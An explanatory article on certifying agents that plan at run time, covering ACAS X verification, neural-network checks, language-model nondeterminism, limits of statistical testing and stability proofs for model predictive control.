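# Certifying agents that compute their decisions at run time

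## What is an agent that works out its decisions at run time?

In control engineering and artificial intelligence, an agent is a machine or program that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. Some agents follow a rule, set before they are switched on, that gives the action for every situation. Others run a procedure to work out each action when they need it. For example, a chess program may search through possible continuations before each move, and a language model may write pages of reasoning before it edits a file.

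Such a system is difficult to approve for use because an engineer can't inspect its decisions entry by entry, as they could with a finished rule. They can inspect only the program, and they have to run it to find out what it will do in a particular situation.

### A robot on four squares

A robot moves along a track of four squares in a row, numbered 1 to 4, with a charger on square 4. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the number of the robot's square. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as step left, step right or stay. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An engineer could write this robot's policy in one line: step right on squares 1, 2 and 3, and stay on square 4. This is an *explicit policy*, which is computed and stored before use. The robot looks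 up its square and takes the action listed for it.

Instead of the table, the robot could use a *planner*, a program that searches for a good course of action from the current state. The planner needs a *model of the world*, a description it can use to predict the result of an action. In this small model, moving right adds one to the square number, moving left subtracts one, and a step off either end has no effect. The planner tries all 27 sequences of three moves in the model and picks one that reaches the charger soonest. The robot makes the first move of that sequence and then plans again. If no sequence reaches the charger, or the robot is already there, it stays put.

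This robot moves exactly as it did with the table. Its policy is now implicit, because the planning program determines what the robot would do on each square but nobody has written those actions out. A policy covers more than a plan. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from one given starting state to a goal, whereas a policy has to cover all the states.

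The planner's *compute budget* is the amount of computation it may use on each decision. If the budget is reduced from 27 sequences to 9, the planner can look only two moves ahead. No two-move sequence from square 1 reaches the charger, so the robot stays on square 1 forever, while on the other squares it behaves as before. The policy has changed even though the program and the model are the same. Tests at the larger budget would therefore not show what the robot does on square 1 at the smaller one.

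Planning at run time does, however, make it easier to adapt to changes. If somebody puts a box on square 3, a robot that follows the stored table keeps driving into it until an engineer computes a new table. A robot that plans needs only a corrected model, and from its next decision it waits instead of pushing. In a world with more states than anyone could list, planning at run time may also be the only option, because the planner works out answers only for the states the agent meets.

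### ACAS X, a policy computed before take-off

Collision avoidance on airliners provides a full-sized example of the robot's table. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that detect an impending mid-air collision and advise the pilot how to avoid it. It uses a table of numbers in place of the hand-written rules of its predecessor, TCAS, which large passenger aircraft must carry. TCAS applies those rules to straight-line projections of each aircraft's path. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that even small changes to the rules affected collision risk and alert rates in ways that engineers found hard to predict.

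To build the table, designers first describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a probabilistic model of how each action changes the state, and numerical penalties or rewards. For the version that issues climb and descend advisories, the state holds the relative altitude of the two aircraft, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time left until they lose horizontal separation. The model allows for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond late. Designers assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing or reversing an advisory.

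A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of potential collision, where the costs are known. For each state *s* and action *a* it computes

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the minimum is the cost of the best action a′ available there. If an action leads to a state of cost 10 with probability 0.6 and to one of cost 20 with probability 0.4, its expected future cost is 14. The calculation fills in one time step completely and then moves to the step before it. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, put the size of the problem at up to 10 million states. An early version took about ten minutes on a single processor thread and produced a table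 of about 300 megabytes.

Once a second, the system estimates the state from its sensors, averages the stored values over the states the aircraft might be in, and selects the advisory with the best average. It does no optimisation in flight. The table is most of the policy, but the system also interpolates between the table's grid points and adds some penalties at run time, for instance to suppress a descend advisory close to the ground.

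The table exists before take-off, so people can examine it in advance. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) did this for a version intended for airliners in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. For each advisory, they derived a "safe region", the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). They proved these regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. Then they compared the regions with the table's advisory at all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

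With a pilot who takes three seconds to react, 97.7% of the points were either safe or impossible for any advisory to make safe. At the remaining 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a provably safe alternative existed, but the table did not select it. In one such case, a "do not climb" advisory turned a harmless crossing into a collision course. The developers traced it largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing and began improving them. The 2.3% probably overstates the danger, because the analysis treated each advisory as final, while ACAS X would often have corrected itself a few seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues also assumed perfect sensors and straight flight, and they did not check the costs added in flight or the advisories between grid points.

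### Three ways of planning at run time

*Model predictive control* (MPC) is a method for steering physical systems such as vehicles and industrial plants. Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, describes the simplest version. Its model, x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k), predicts the next state x from the present state and the control input u. At each time step the controller predicts N steps ahead (the horizon) and finds the sequence of inputs that minimizes a weighted sum of squared states and inputs while keeping both within their limits. A heavier weight on the states returns the system to its target faster, and a heavier weight on the inputs makes the control gentler. The controller applies only the first input, then measures the new state and solves the problem again. Each calculation ends when the solver has found the minimum to within a set tolerance, or when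 the next input is due. Control theorists have found conditions that guarantee the problem stays solvable from one step to the next.

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) suits problems with distinct moves, above all games, where the possible futures branch too quickly to list. Its model of the world is a simulator that plays out a move and returns the resulting state. Pozanco and colleagues break each pass of the search, or visit, into four steps. The program follows the tree of already examined futures to its edge, adds a new move there, estimates the value of the resulting position (classically by simulating play from it), and updates the statistics of every move on the path. A selection formula divides the visits between moves that have scored well and moves the search has hardly tried. The search has no natural stopping point short of exhausting the tree, so the designer sets a limit on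 visits or seconds. When the search reaches that limit, the program typically plays the move it has visited most.

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Whatever lets them anticipate the result of an action is spread through billions of learned weights and the text they have produced so far, rather than held in a separate model of the world. Developers turn such a model into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, memory, retries and limits. The reasoning ends when the model generates a token that closes it or reaches the developer's cap. The same request can lead to different amounts of reasoning and different actions each time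 it is run.

For certification, the most useful way to compare these systems is by how much of each an outsider can check separately from the rest. With MPC, engineers can compare the predictive equation with measurements from the real plant and test whether a proposed solution meets the mathematical conditions for a minimum. An MCTS chess program can simulate the game exactly from its rules, but the value it gives a move is an estimate that more visits may revise. A reasoning model has no separate predictive equation or simulator to examine. Unlike in the other two, training has also shaped when it stops, so the system under examination partly determines how much computation goes into a decision.

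### Testing, verification, validation and certification

Testing means running a system on chosen cases and looking at what it does. Verification shows that the system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The strictest form of verification is a proof that covers every case. Validation asks whether the system does its job in the real world, where the specification may be wrong. Certification is an authority's decision to accept the system for a stated use. Usage varies a good deal between fields. Katz and colleagues, for instance, discuss simulation, formal proof and flight trials under the heading of validation.

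ACAS X went through most of this. Its developers simulated encounters drawn from a statistical model of air traffic, which researchers had built from nine months of radar tracks. Plain random sampling works badly because near misses are so rare. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, the simulator has to run billions of encounters. Analysts therefore simulate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and correct for the bias afterwards. Two development flight tests of the airliner version covered 279 scripted encounters, and line pilots then flew with it across the United States for nine months. Standards bodies publish the required performance together with the decision logic as program code. Aviation authorities turn the standard into instructions for manufacturers, and a manufacturer that shows compliance receives approval to install the equipment on a particular type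 of aircraft.

The difference between testing and proof is clearest in the neural-network versions of ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu's table of turn advisories needs more than 2 gigabytes, too much for typical certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in under 3 megabytes. The table has a finite number of entries, but the networks produce an output for any combination of distances, angles and speeds, so no list of test cases can cover every input.

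*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for this problem. The networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The solver treats the network as a set of linear equations plus one such rule per unit, and searches for an input that would violate a given property. It considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to, which keeps the search manageable. It either finds a violation or proves that none exists, though rounding errors in its arithmetic mean the result is not quite guaranteed.

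The solver proved six of ten properties on every network checked. It proved a seventh on 41 networks, which took about 110 hours, and ran out of time on 4 others. It also ran out of time on an eighth property. It found violations of the remaining two, one of them on 35 networks, which the researchers later judged acceptable. Solvers have become much faster since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists ACAS Xu queries that current tools settle in about one to 90 seconds.

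All of these properties concern a single output of a network, such as whether it ever outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. But a collision depends on a sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the complete loop of outputs and motion. They rounded the state to a grid before it entered the network, which left a finite number of cases, and worked backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, to find the states that could have led to it. If a chain of these states reached the edge of the system's range, they had found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a collision.

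The search found such encounters within a minute, and they also ended in collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into the intruder's path. Random testing would very likely have missed many of these cases. For aircraft converging in altitude, a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about seven collisions in total.

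### The parts of a certificate

In the study of such systems a certificate need not be a document with a stamp on it. The word covers any claim about a system's behaviour, together with the assumptions behind it, the operating conditions in which it applies and the evidence for it. Bak and Tran also obtained a positive result, and all four parts are easy to pick out:

- **Claim:** the system never allows a near mid-air collision, checked once a second.
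- **Assumptions:** perfect sensors, immediate and exact obedience to advisories, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.
- **Operating conditions:** the aircraft's own speed lies between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second.
- **Evidence:** an exhaustive backward search through 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes.

The certificate does not apply outside those terms. Bak and Tran found a collision at 964 feet per second, just below the permitted range. The certificate also covers only the version that rounds its inputs, so the proof does not carry over to the original network, even at the same speeds.

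Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, chose an easier claim to prove. Working with simplified open-source relatives of ACAS X, they trained networks to reproduce the tables, ran them at every grid point, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network got it wrong. The networks alone matched the tables at 99.65% of points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the stored corrections, both systems match at every point, and they take up about 5 and 223 mebibytes. The guarantee does not depend on how well the training went, because a worse network would only have needed a longer list of corrections.

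The proof guarantees that the new system matches the original table at the grid points. Between grid points, the system rounds to the nearest one, and the proof does not show that the resulting advisory is right. It also does not show that the table is safe, and the new system reproduces any bad advisory in it. The horizontal system assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, but a certified product must handle a much wider range of speeds. The check was possible because dynamic programming had already computed a reference answer for every grid point.

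## Is there really no policy to audit in advance?

The robot on four squares has an implicit policy, but an engineer could easily recover all of it by running the planner once on each square and writing down the four answers. In principle, the same goes for any planner. Once its developers have fixed the code, the learned weights, the compute budget and the random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator), the program returns one action for each *history*, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. So a policy exists before release, as a function from histories to actions, and an auditor can query it for any history.

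Researchers on planning have long seen it this way. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, write that a planning algorithm "is itself simply a policy", though one that may have to do some computation at each state. For language-model agents, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, express a single step as

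Y = D(P(· | S), R)

Here S is the agent's state (its goal, conversation, memory, tools and surroundings), P is the model's probabilities for the next token, D is the procedure that picks tokens using those probabilities, and R is the state of the random-number generator. If the weights, D, R and the numerical details of the hardware stay the same, the same S always produces the same text Y, which the scaffold turns into an action.

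An auditor therefore has a policy to examine, but no description of it small enough to reason about as a whole. The audit is difficult because there are many situations to check, each query takes substantial computation, and some inputs change the function after the audit.

### Too many situations

Kearns and colleagues point out that writing out a general policy for N states takes space on the order of N. That was manageable for the robot and for ACAS X. But Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible 20-token continuations, each roughly a sentence long, for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. An agent's history can run to many thousands of tokens.

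A policy with enough regularity doesn't need a table. One line was enough for the robot, and engineers can compile some small controllers into a manageable set of rules. But there is no general method for doing this. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) constructs decision problems that have compact descriptions but whose optimal policies have no succinct form in any standard parametric family. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) proves a related result for circuits of logic gates with a fixed number of layers. For a broad class of problems, a small circuit of this kind can describe how the world responds to actions, but one that computes the optimal Q-values (the numbers ACAS X stores in its table) must be exponentially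 large.

Both results concern optimal behaviour in problems that the researchers chose for the proof, so a particular planner's policy may well be simpler. The results also don't rule out every short description of a policy, since the planner's own code is one. But reading the code doesn't reveal what the planner will decide, and running it to find out is slow.

For this reason, *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) studies the planner POMCP through recordings of its decisions.

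### Costly queries

The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues shows why deciding at run time can take so much computation. From the current state, it tries each available action C times in a simulator, then does the same from every resulting state, and continues to a depth of H moves. It then works back from the end of this tree, averaging over the samples of each action and keeping the best action at each level. The method is attractive because the time for one decision doesn't depend on the number of states in the world, but with k actions that time grows as (kC)^H. With two actions and three samples of each, every state in the tree has six successors, so a search ten moves deep reaches about 60 million end points. Kearns and colleagues showed that exponential growth with depth is unavoidable without further assumptions about the problem.

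When auditors query a planner that computes its decisions at run time, they have to wait for that computation in every situation they try. With a stored table, they could look up the same decision almost at once.

### Inputs that change after the audit

Cutting the robot's budget left it stuck on square 1, but budgets often change less visibly. If a developer sets the limit in seconds, a busy processor completes fewer visits before the deadline, so the decision depends partly on the machine's load. Parallel threads that share a search tree can also update it in a different order on each run, and this may change which move gets the most visits. A reasoning model may answer differently when its developer raises its token limit.

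Agents built on language models have many more such inputs. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, memory, the set of available tools, parsing rules, retries, timeouts, and live replies from databases and web pages. Fixing the random seed controls none of them. In one of their examples, a customer-support agent receives the same message several times. It asks a clarifying question in one run, checks the account first in another, and recommends passing the case to a human in another.

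The claim that a policy exists still holds if history, machine load, tool behaviour and timing all count as inputs to the function. The auditor then has to cover combinations of these inputs, many of which the developer can't control or foresee. Alternatively, the developer can freeze the configuration, which makes the audit easier but limits its result to that configuration.

### The same prompt can give different answers

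A language model may give different outputs for the same visible input at the same settings. Some of this variation is deliberate, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so its output should never vary.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

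The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition, so other people's requests can change a user's answer. Many engineers had blamed parallel processor cores finishing at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this isn't the main cause, since the routines that compute a model's next token normally add in a fixed order for a given batch. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user can arrange that.

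The lab rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), they reduced the overhead from about 62% to about 34%.

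Later work has tried to reduce the slowdown further. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request that needed a repeatable answer joined ten that didn't, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%. It instead generates text the fast way, checks it under fixed conditions and redoes any part that differs, so most of the extra computation goes to the requests that need repeatable answers. *CoRun* (2026) pads the computations to controlled sizes. In tests on three large models, this gave repeatable output with 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-invariant method.

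Answers can also vary without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined requests sent one at a time, so that no other traffic could interfere. Servers often save and reuse the computation for the opening of a prompt, which changes how many tokens they process together. That alone can change the answer, and storing the model's numbers at lower precision increases the effect. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0.

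Operators can get repeatable output if they control the serving software and keep its version and the hardware fixed, and the overhead of doing so is falling. This helps auditors a good deal because they can replay a failure and confirm that a fix works, but it doesn't help with prompts that nobody has tried. Where outputs vary, auditors can still measure how often they are bad.

### What a clean test record supports

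Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well for n above about 30. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who were reporting new keyhole operations as free of serious complications. None of the published series he selected contained a major blood vessel injury that led to death or loss of a limb, but the data were still compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

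By this rule, 3,000 clean runs support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A system that failed once in 1,000 runs would pass the test only about 5% of the time. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how the agent is used. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could pass this test and still fail a thousand times a day.

The calculation also depends on how the tester chose the runs. Thirty prompts repeated a hundred times each are not 3,000 independent samples of the situations an agent will meet. The test tasks have to come from the same distribution as the real ones, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for the worst input. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure, which is difficult if the agent's work takes an expert hours to check.

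The number of runs grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. If each run takes one minute and the runs follow one another, the rule gives these figures:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 2 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 6 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 5,700 years |

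### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical equipment on civil aircraft has to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testing would take to demonstrate reliability of this order. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so a tester with one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

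They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

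Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance that a system runs for a further time t, after a clean period t₀, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

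After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion. Someone with strong prior reasons for confidence needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. A developer's good record doesn't provide enough confidence. If all ten earlier products met the requirement, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

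These arguments apply to black-box testing, and they don't set one limit for all systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier paper. What testing can show depends on the system and the evidence, and cheap computers now make very long simulated tests feasible. Such tests leave doubt about whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the results judges them correctly. For example, the estimates from simulated encounters for ACAS X could be only as good as the statistical model of air traffic behind them.

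### Fixed neural networks are hard to audit too

These problems also affect agents that don't plan. A large neural network that maps each observation straight to an action has a fixed policy, and an auditor can inspect all its weights, but nobody can read them as a list of rules. Even for the 45 small networks of ACAS Xu, the *Reluplex* solver ran out of time on some properties. An auditor of a large network that does no run-time search still has too many situations to check and faces the same statistical limits.

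Run-time computation makes the job harder in specific ways. A verifier for a fixed network has to analyse one pass through a known set of equations. For a reasoning model it would have to follow thousands of passes, each of which depends on the tokens chosen before it, and the number of passes isn't known beforehand. The budget becomes another input to cover, and tests take longer. Butler and Finelli give the expected time to the first failure as

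test time = (time per test × number of inputs in a mission) / allowed probability of failure

Take an agent that makes one decision an hour on a ten-hour mission, with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is about 32 years, which a tester with many computers could manage. If the agent reasons for a minute before each decision, the expected testing time rises to about 19,000 years.

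A planner can also be easier to audit. In the problems that Zhu and colleagues describe, a small circuit can represent the rules of the world but not the optimal values. An auditor could check a planner's model of such a world directly, whereas a network trained to store the values would contain nothing so compact to check. The auditor would still have to establish that the search uses the model correctly and has enough time to do so.

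### Claims that need no written-out policy

Mathematicians routinely prove things about a program without listing its outputs. Kearns and colleagues proved that their planner's expected long-run reward is within a chosen amount ε of the best possible from every state, even when the number of states is infinite. The proof relies on the structure of the algorithm, so it doesn't require checking each state.

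The guarantee assumes a correct simulator and a very large amount of computation. With two actions, rewards that lose a tenth of their weight at each step, and an ε of one tenth of the maximum value, the theorem's formula gives about 10^870 operations per decision. A usable planner must search far less, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also concerns average reward, and a planner with a high average can still occasionally do something dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini caution that proofs in general apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description.

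Other claims cover every output that the system can release. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a sensor and a simple check that cancels any step onto an occupied square. The claim that the robot never drives into a box then holds for every plan, budget and random seed. The auditor has to examine the check and the sensor, but not the planner. This assumes that staying put is safe and that boxes don't move. An aircraft can't stay put in flight, so its designers would have to prove that a safe alternative is always available when the check rejects an action.

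Statistical claims describe the outcomes of the whole agent. For example, after 3,000 independent runs without a failure, a developer might state with 95% confidence that a particular model version, with a particular scaffold and a cap of 20,000 tokens, fails on fewer than 0.1% of tasks from a named source. Nobody needs to know what the agent would do in any situation outside the sample. If the developer raises the cap, replaces a tool or takes on a different kind of task, the old runs no longer support the figure.

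## What can be proved in advance about a model predictive controller?

Before engineers switch on a model predictive controller, they can prove that it will find a permitted plan at every step and bring the system to its target. The proofs concern the controller's plans rather than its action in each state, and the basic versions assume that the real system does exactly what the model predicts. *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) sets out the standard proofs.

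### The planning problem

From the measured state x, the controller searches for a plan of N inputs, u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1), that minimises

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

and meets three conditions:

- The planned states start at the measured state and follow the model, so x(0) = x and x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)).
- Every input and every state stays within its limits, such as the strength of a motor or the edge of a road.
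- The last state, x(N), lies in a chosen *terminal set* T.

The *stage cost* ℓ of a single step is zero when the system rests at its target and grows with the distance from it. The *terminal cost* F replaces all the stage costs beyond the horizon N. A plan that meets the conditions is *feasible*. As before, the controller carries out only the first input of the best feasible plan and then plans again.

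The terminal set compensates for the short horizon. Suppose a car travelling 5 metres per time step is 10 metres from a wall, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 1 metre per step in each step. A planner that looks two steps ahead, with no terminal set, does not have to slow down, because two steps of 5 metres end exactly at the wall. After one of those steps the wall is 5 metres away, but under full braking the car would still travel 4 metres and then 3, so no feasible plan is left. If the car had braked at once, it would have stopped in time, after travelling 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres. A terminal set that contains only states from which the car can still stop would have made the planner brake at the start.

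An infinite horizon would have the same effect, but Rawlings and colleagues consider the general infinite-horizon problem unsolvable with today's computational methods.

### Why the next problem always has a solution

For example, suppose a cart runs on a straight track with a charger at position 0. At each step k, the input u(k) moves the cart from position x(k) to x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and the motor limits u to between −1 and 1. The horizon is 3 steps and the stage cost is x² + u². Every plan must end at the charger, so the terminal set is the single point 0, and the terminal cost is zero.

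From x = 2.5 the best plan is −1, −1, −0.5. It takes the cart through 1.5 and 0.5 to 0, and it costs

(6.25 + 1) + (2.25 + 1) + (0.25 + 0.25) = 11.0

The controller carries out the first −1 and the cart arrives at 1.5. We can show without running a solver that a feasible plan exists there. The rest of the old plan, −1 and −0.5, still leads to the charger, where the cart can stay put for one step, so the shifted plan −1, −0.5, 0 meets every condition. The same construction works at every later step, so a controller that starts with a feasible plan always has one. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*.

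For other systems, the argument works only if there is a safe final move from wherever the old plan ended. Designers therefore choose the terminal set so that, from each state in it, some permitted input keeps the system inside it. The simplest choice is a single resting point. Fink recommends a larger set where possible, because a small one leaves fewer states from which the controller can start. If the cart has three moves of at most 1 and its plan must end at the charger, it must start within 3 of the charger. If the plan may end anywhere within 1 of the charger, the cart can start up to 4 away. The safe final move is then u = −x, which takes the cart to 0.

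### Why the state reaches the target

The shifted plan also shows that the cost falls. From 1.5, its cost is (2.25 + 1) + (0.25 + 0.25) + 0 = 3.75. This is 7.25 less than the old plan's 11.0, and the difference is exactly the cost of the old plan's first stage, which the cart has already completed. The solver's new plan can't have a higher cost than the shifted one. The best plan from 1.5 is −0.9375, −0.375, −0.1875, with a cost of about 3.66.

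To state this for any system, let V(x) be the cost of the best plan from x, let x⁺ be the next state, and let s be the safe final input. The shifted plan drops the first stage cost and adds one step at the end, so

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)) + [ℓ(x(N), s) + F(f(x(N), s)) − F(x(N))]

Designers choose F so that the bracket is never positive. When the cart may end within 1 of the charger, the safe move u = −x costs x² + u² = 2x² and brings it to 0, so F(x) = 2x² makes the bracket exactly zero. What remains is

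V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0))

V is never negative, and at every step it falls by at least the stage cost. The stage costs over the whole run therefore add up to no more than the initial value of V, so they must shrink towards zero, and the state approaches the target.

For the cart at 2.5, the total is therefore at most 11.0, however long it runs. Each step that begins more than 1 from the charger adds more than 1 to the total, so there can be at most ten such steps. The actual number is two, so the bound is crude, but it can be found without simulation.

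Control theorists call a function that falls in this way a *Lyapunov function*. Rawlings and colleagues compare it to the energy of a mechanical system, which friction drains until the system comes to rest. Stability also requires that a system that starts near its target stay near it. For the cart that must end its plans at 0, V equals 1.625x² close to the charger. Since V never rises and is always at least x², a cart that starts 0.1 from the charger stays within about 0.13 of it.

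Engineers can find a suitable terminal set T and terminal cost F by standard calculations. For a linear model, they pick a simple feedback rule that would stabilise the system if there were no limits. F is the total future cost of following this rule, and T is the set of states from which the rule never breaks a limit. For a nonlinear model, they do the same with a linear approximation around the target and shrink T until the approximation is good enough. An auditor can check the model, the limits, T and F once, and that check covers every state from which a first feasible plan exists.

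The cart is simple enough that its policy can also be written as a formula, though the proofs above don't depend on it. The cart moves by −5x/8 when it is within 1.6 of the charger and at full strength when it is between 1.6 and 3 away. Rawlings and colleagues derive a similar formula for the same cart with a horizon of 2 and no terminal set. They add that finding such a formula is usually intractable when the system has limits or nonlinearities and many state variables.

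These stability proofs depend on a stage cost that measures distance from a target. A plant operator may prefer to minimise spending, and some controllers use the price of materials and energy as the stage cost instead. Rawlings and colleagues prove that if such a controller's plans have to end at a steady state, its average cost over time is no worse than the cost of staying at that state. But the plant need not settle there. For some nonlinear systems a permanent cycle is cheaper than any steady state, and the controller will leave a stable operating point to reach it. To prove stability, engineers need a further condition that rules out such cycles.

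### Stopping the solver early

So far the solver has always found the best plan. For a nonlinear system it often can't, because the planning problem may have many local minima and the next input is due within a fixed time. Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999), in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, established conditions under which the controller still stabilises the system. In the version that Rawlings and colleagues now teach, the controller keeps the shifted plan in memory and repeats these steps:

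1. Measure the state.
2. Try to improve on the shifted plan for as long as time allows.
3. Accept a new plan only if it is feasible and costs no more than the shifted plan. Otherwise keep the shifted plan.
4. Carry out the first input and build the next shifted plan.

The shifted plan already provides the fall in cost that the stability proof needs, so the guarantee holds even if the solver contributes nothing. These are some plans a solver might return for the cart at 1.5, when every plan must end at 0:

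| Plan | Ends at | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −0.5, 0 (the shifted plan) | 0 | 3.75 | kept in reserve |
| −0.9375, −0.375, −0.1875 (the best plan) | 0 | 3.656 | accepted |
| −0.95, −0.4, −0.15 | 0 | 3.66 | accepted |
| −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 4.25 | rejected, too costly |
| −0.9, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.2 | 3.61 | rejected, not feasible |

Engineers often save computation by holding the input constant over several steps, as in the plan with three equal moves, so that the solver has fewer numbers to choose. This breaks the usual proof, because a shifted plan generally no longer fits the pattern of constant blocks. Makarow, Rösmann and Bertram (2021), in *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking*, restore the guarantee by treating the shortcut as one more source of imperfect plans. Their controller stores the ordinary shifted plan and uses the blocked plan only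 when it is better. The guarantee doesn't require a minimum number of solver iterations.

A similar approach works for systems whose inputs include on/off switches. *A Hybrid Perspective on Suboptimal Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) bases its stability analysis on feasible starting plans, so the analysis doesn't require a known convergence rate for the solver. *Fast Switching in Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control* (2024) allows values between on and off during solving, then rounds them and treats the rounding error as a disturbance to the input.

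Under suboptimal MPC, the cart's next move depends on its position, the plan in memory and how far the solver got. Rawlings and colleagues therefore count the stored plan as part of the state, and they prove that the cost falls for every plan the controller could accept. A busy processor may well change what the controller does, but the proof already covers that change. An auditor can concentrate on the acceptance test, which only has to run a plan through the model and add up its cost. Predictive safety filters apply much the same test to actions proposed by another controller. Showing that the solver's code is correct and returns in time requires a separate proof.

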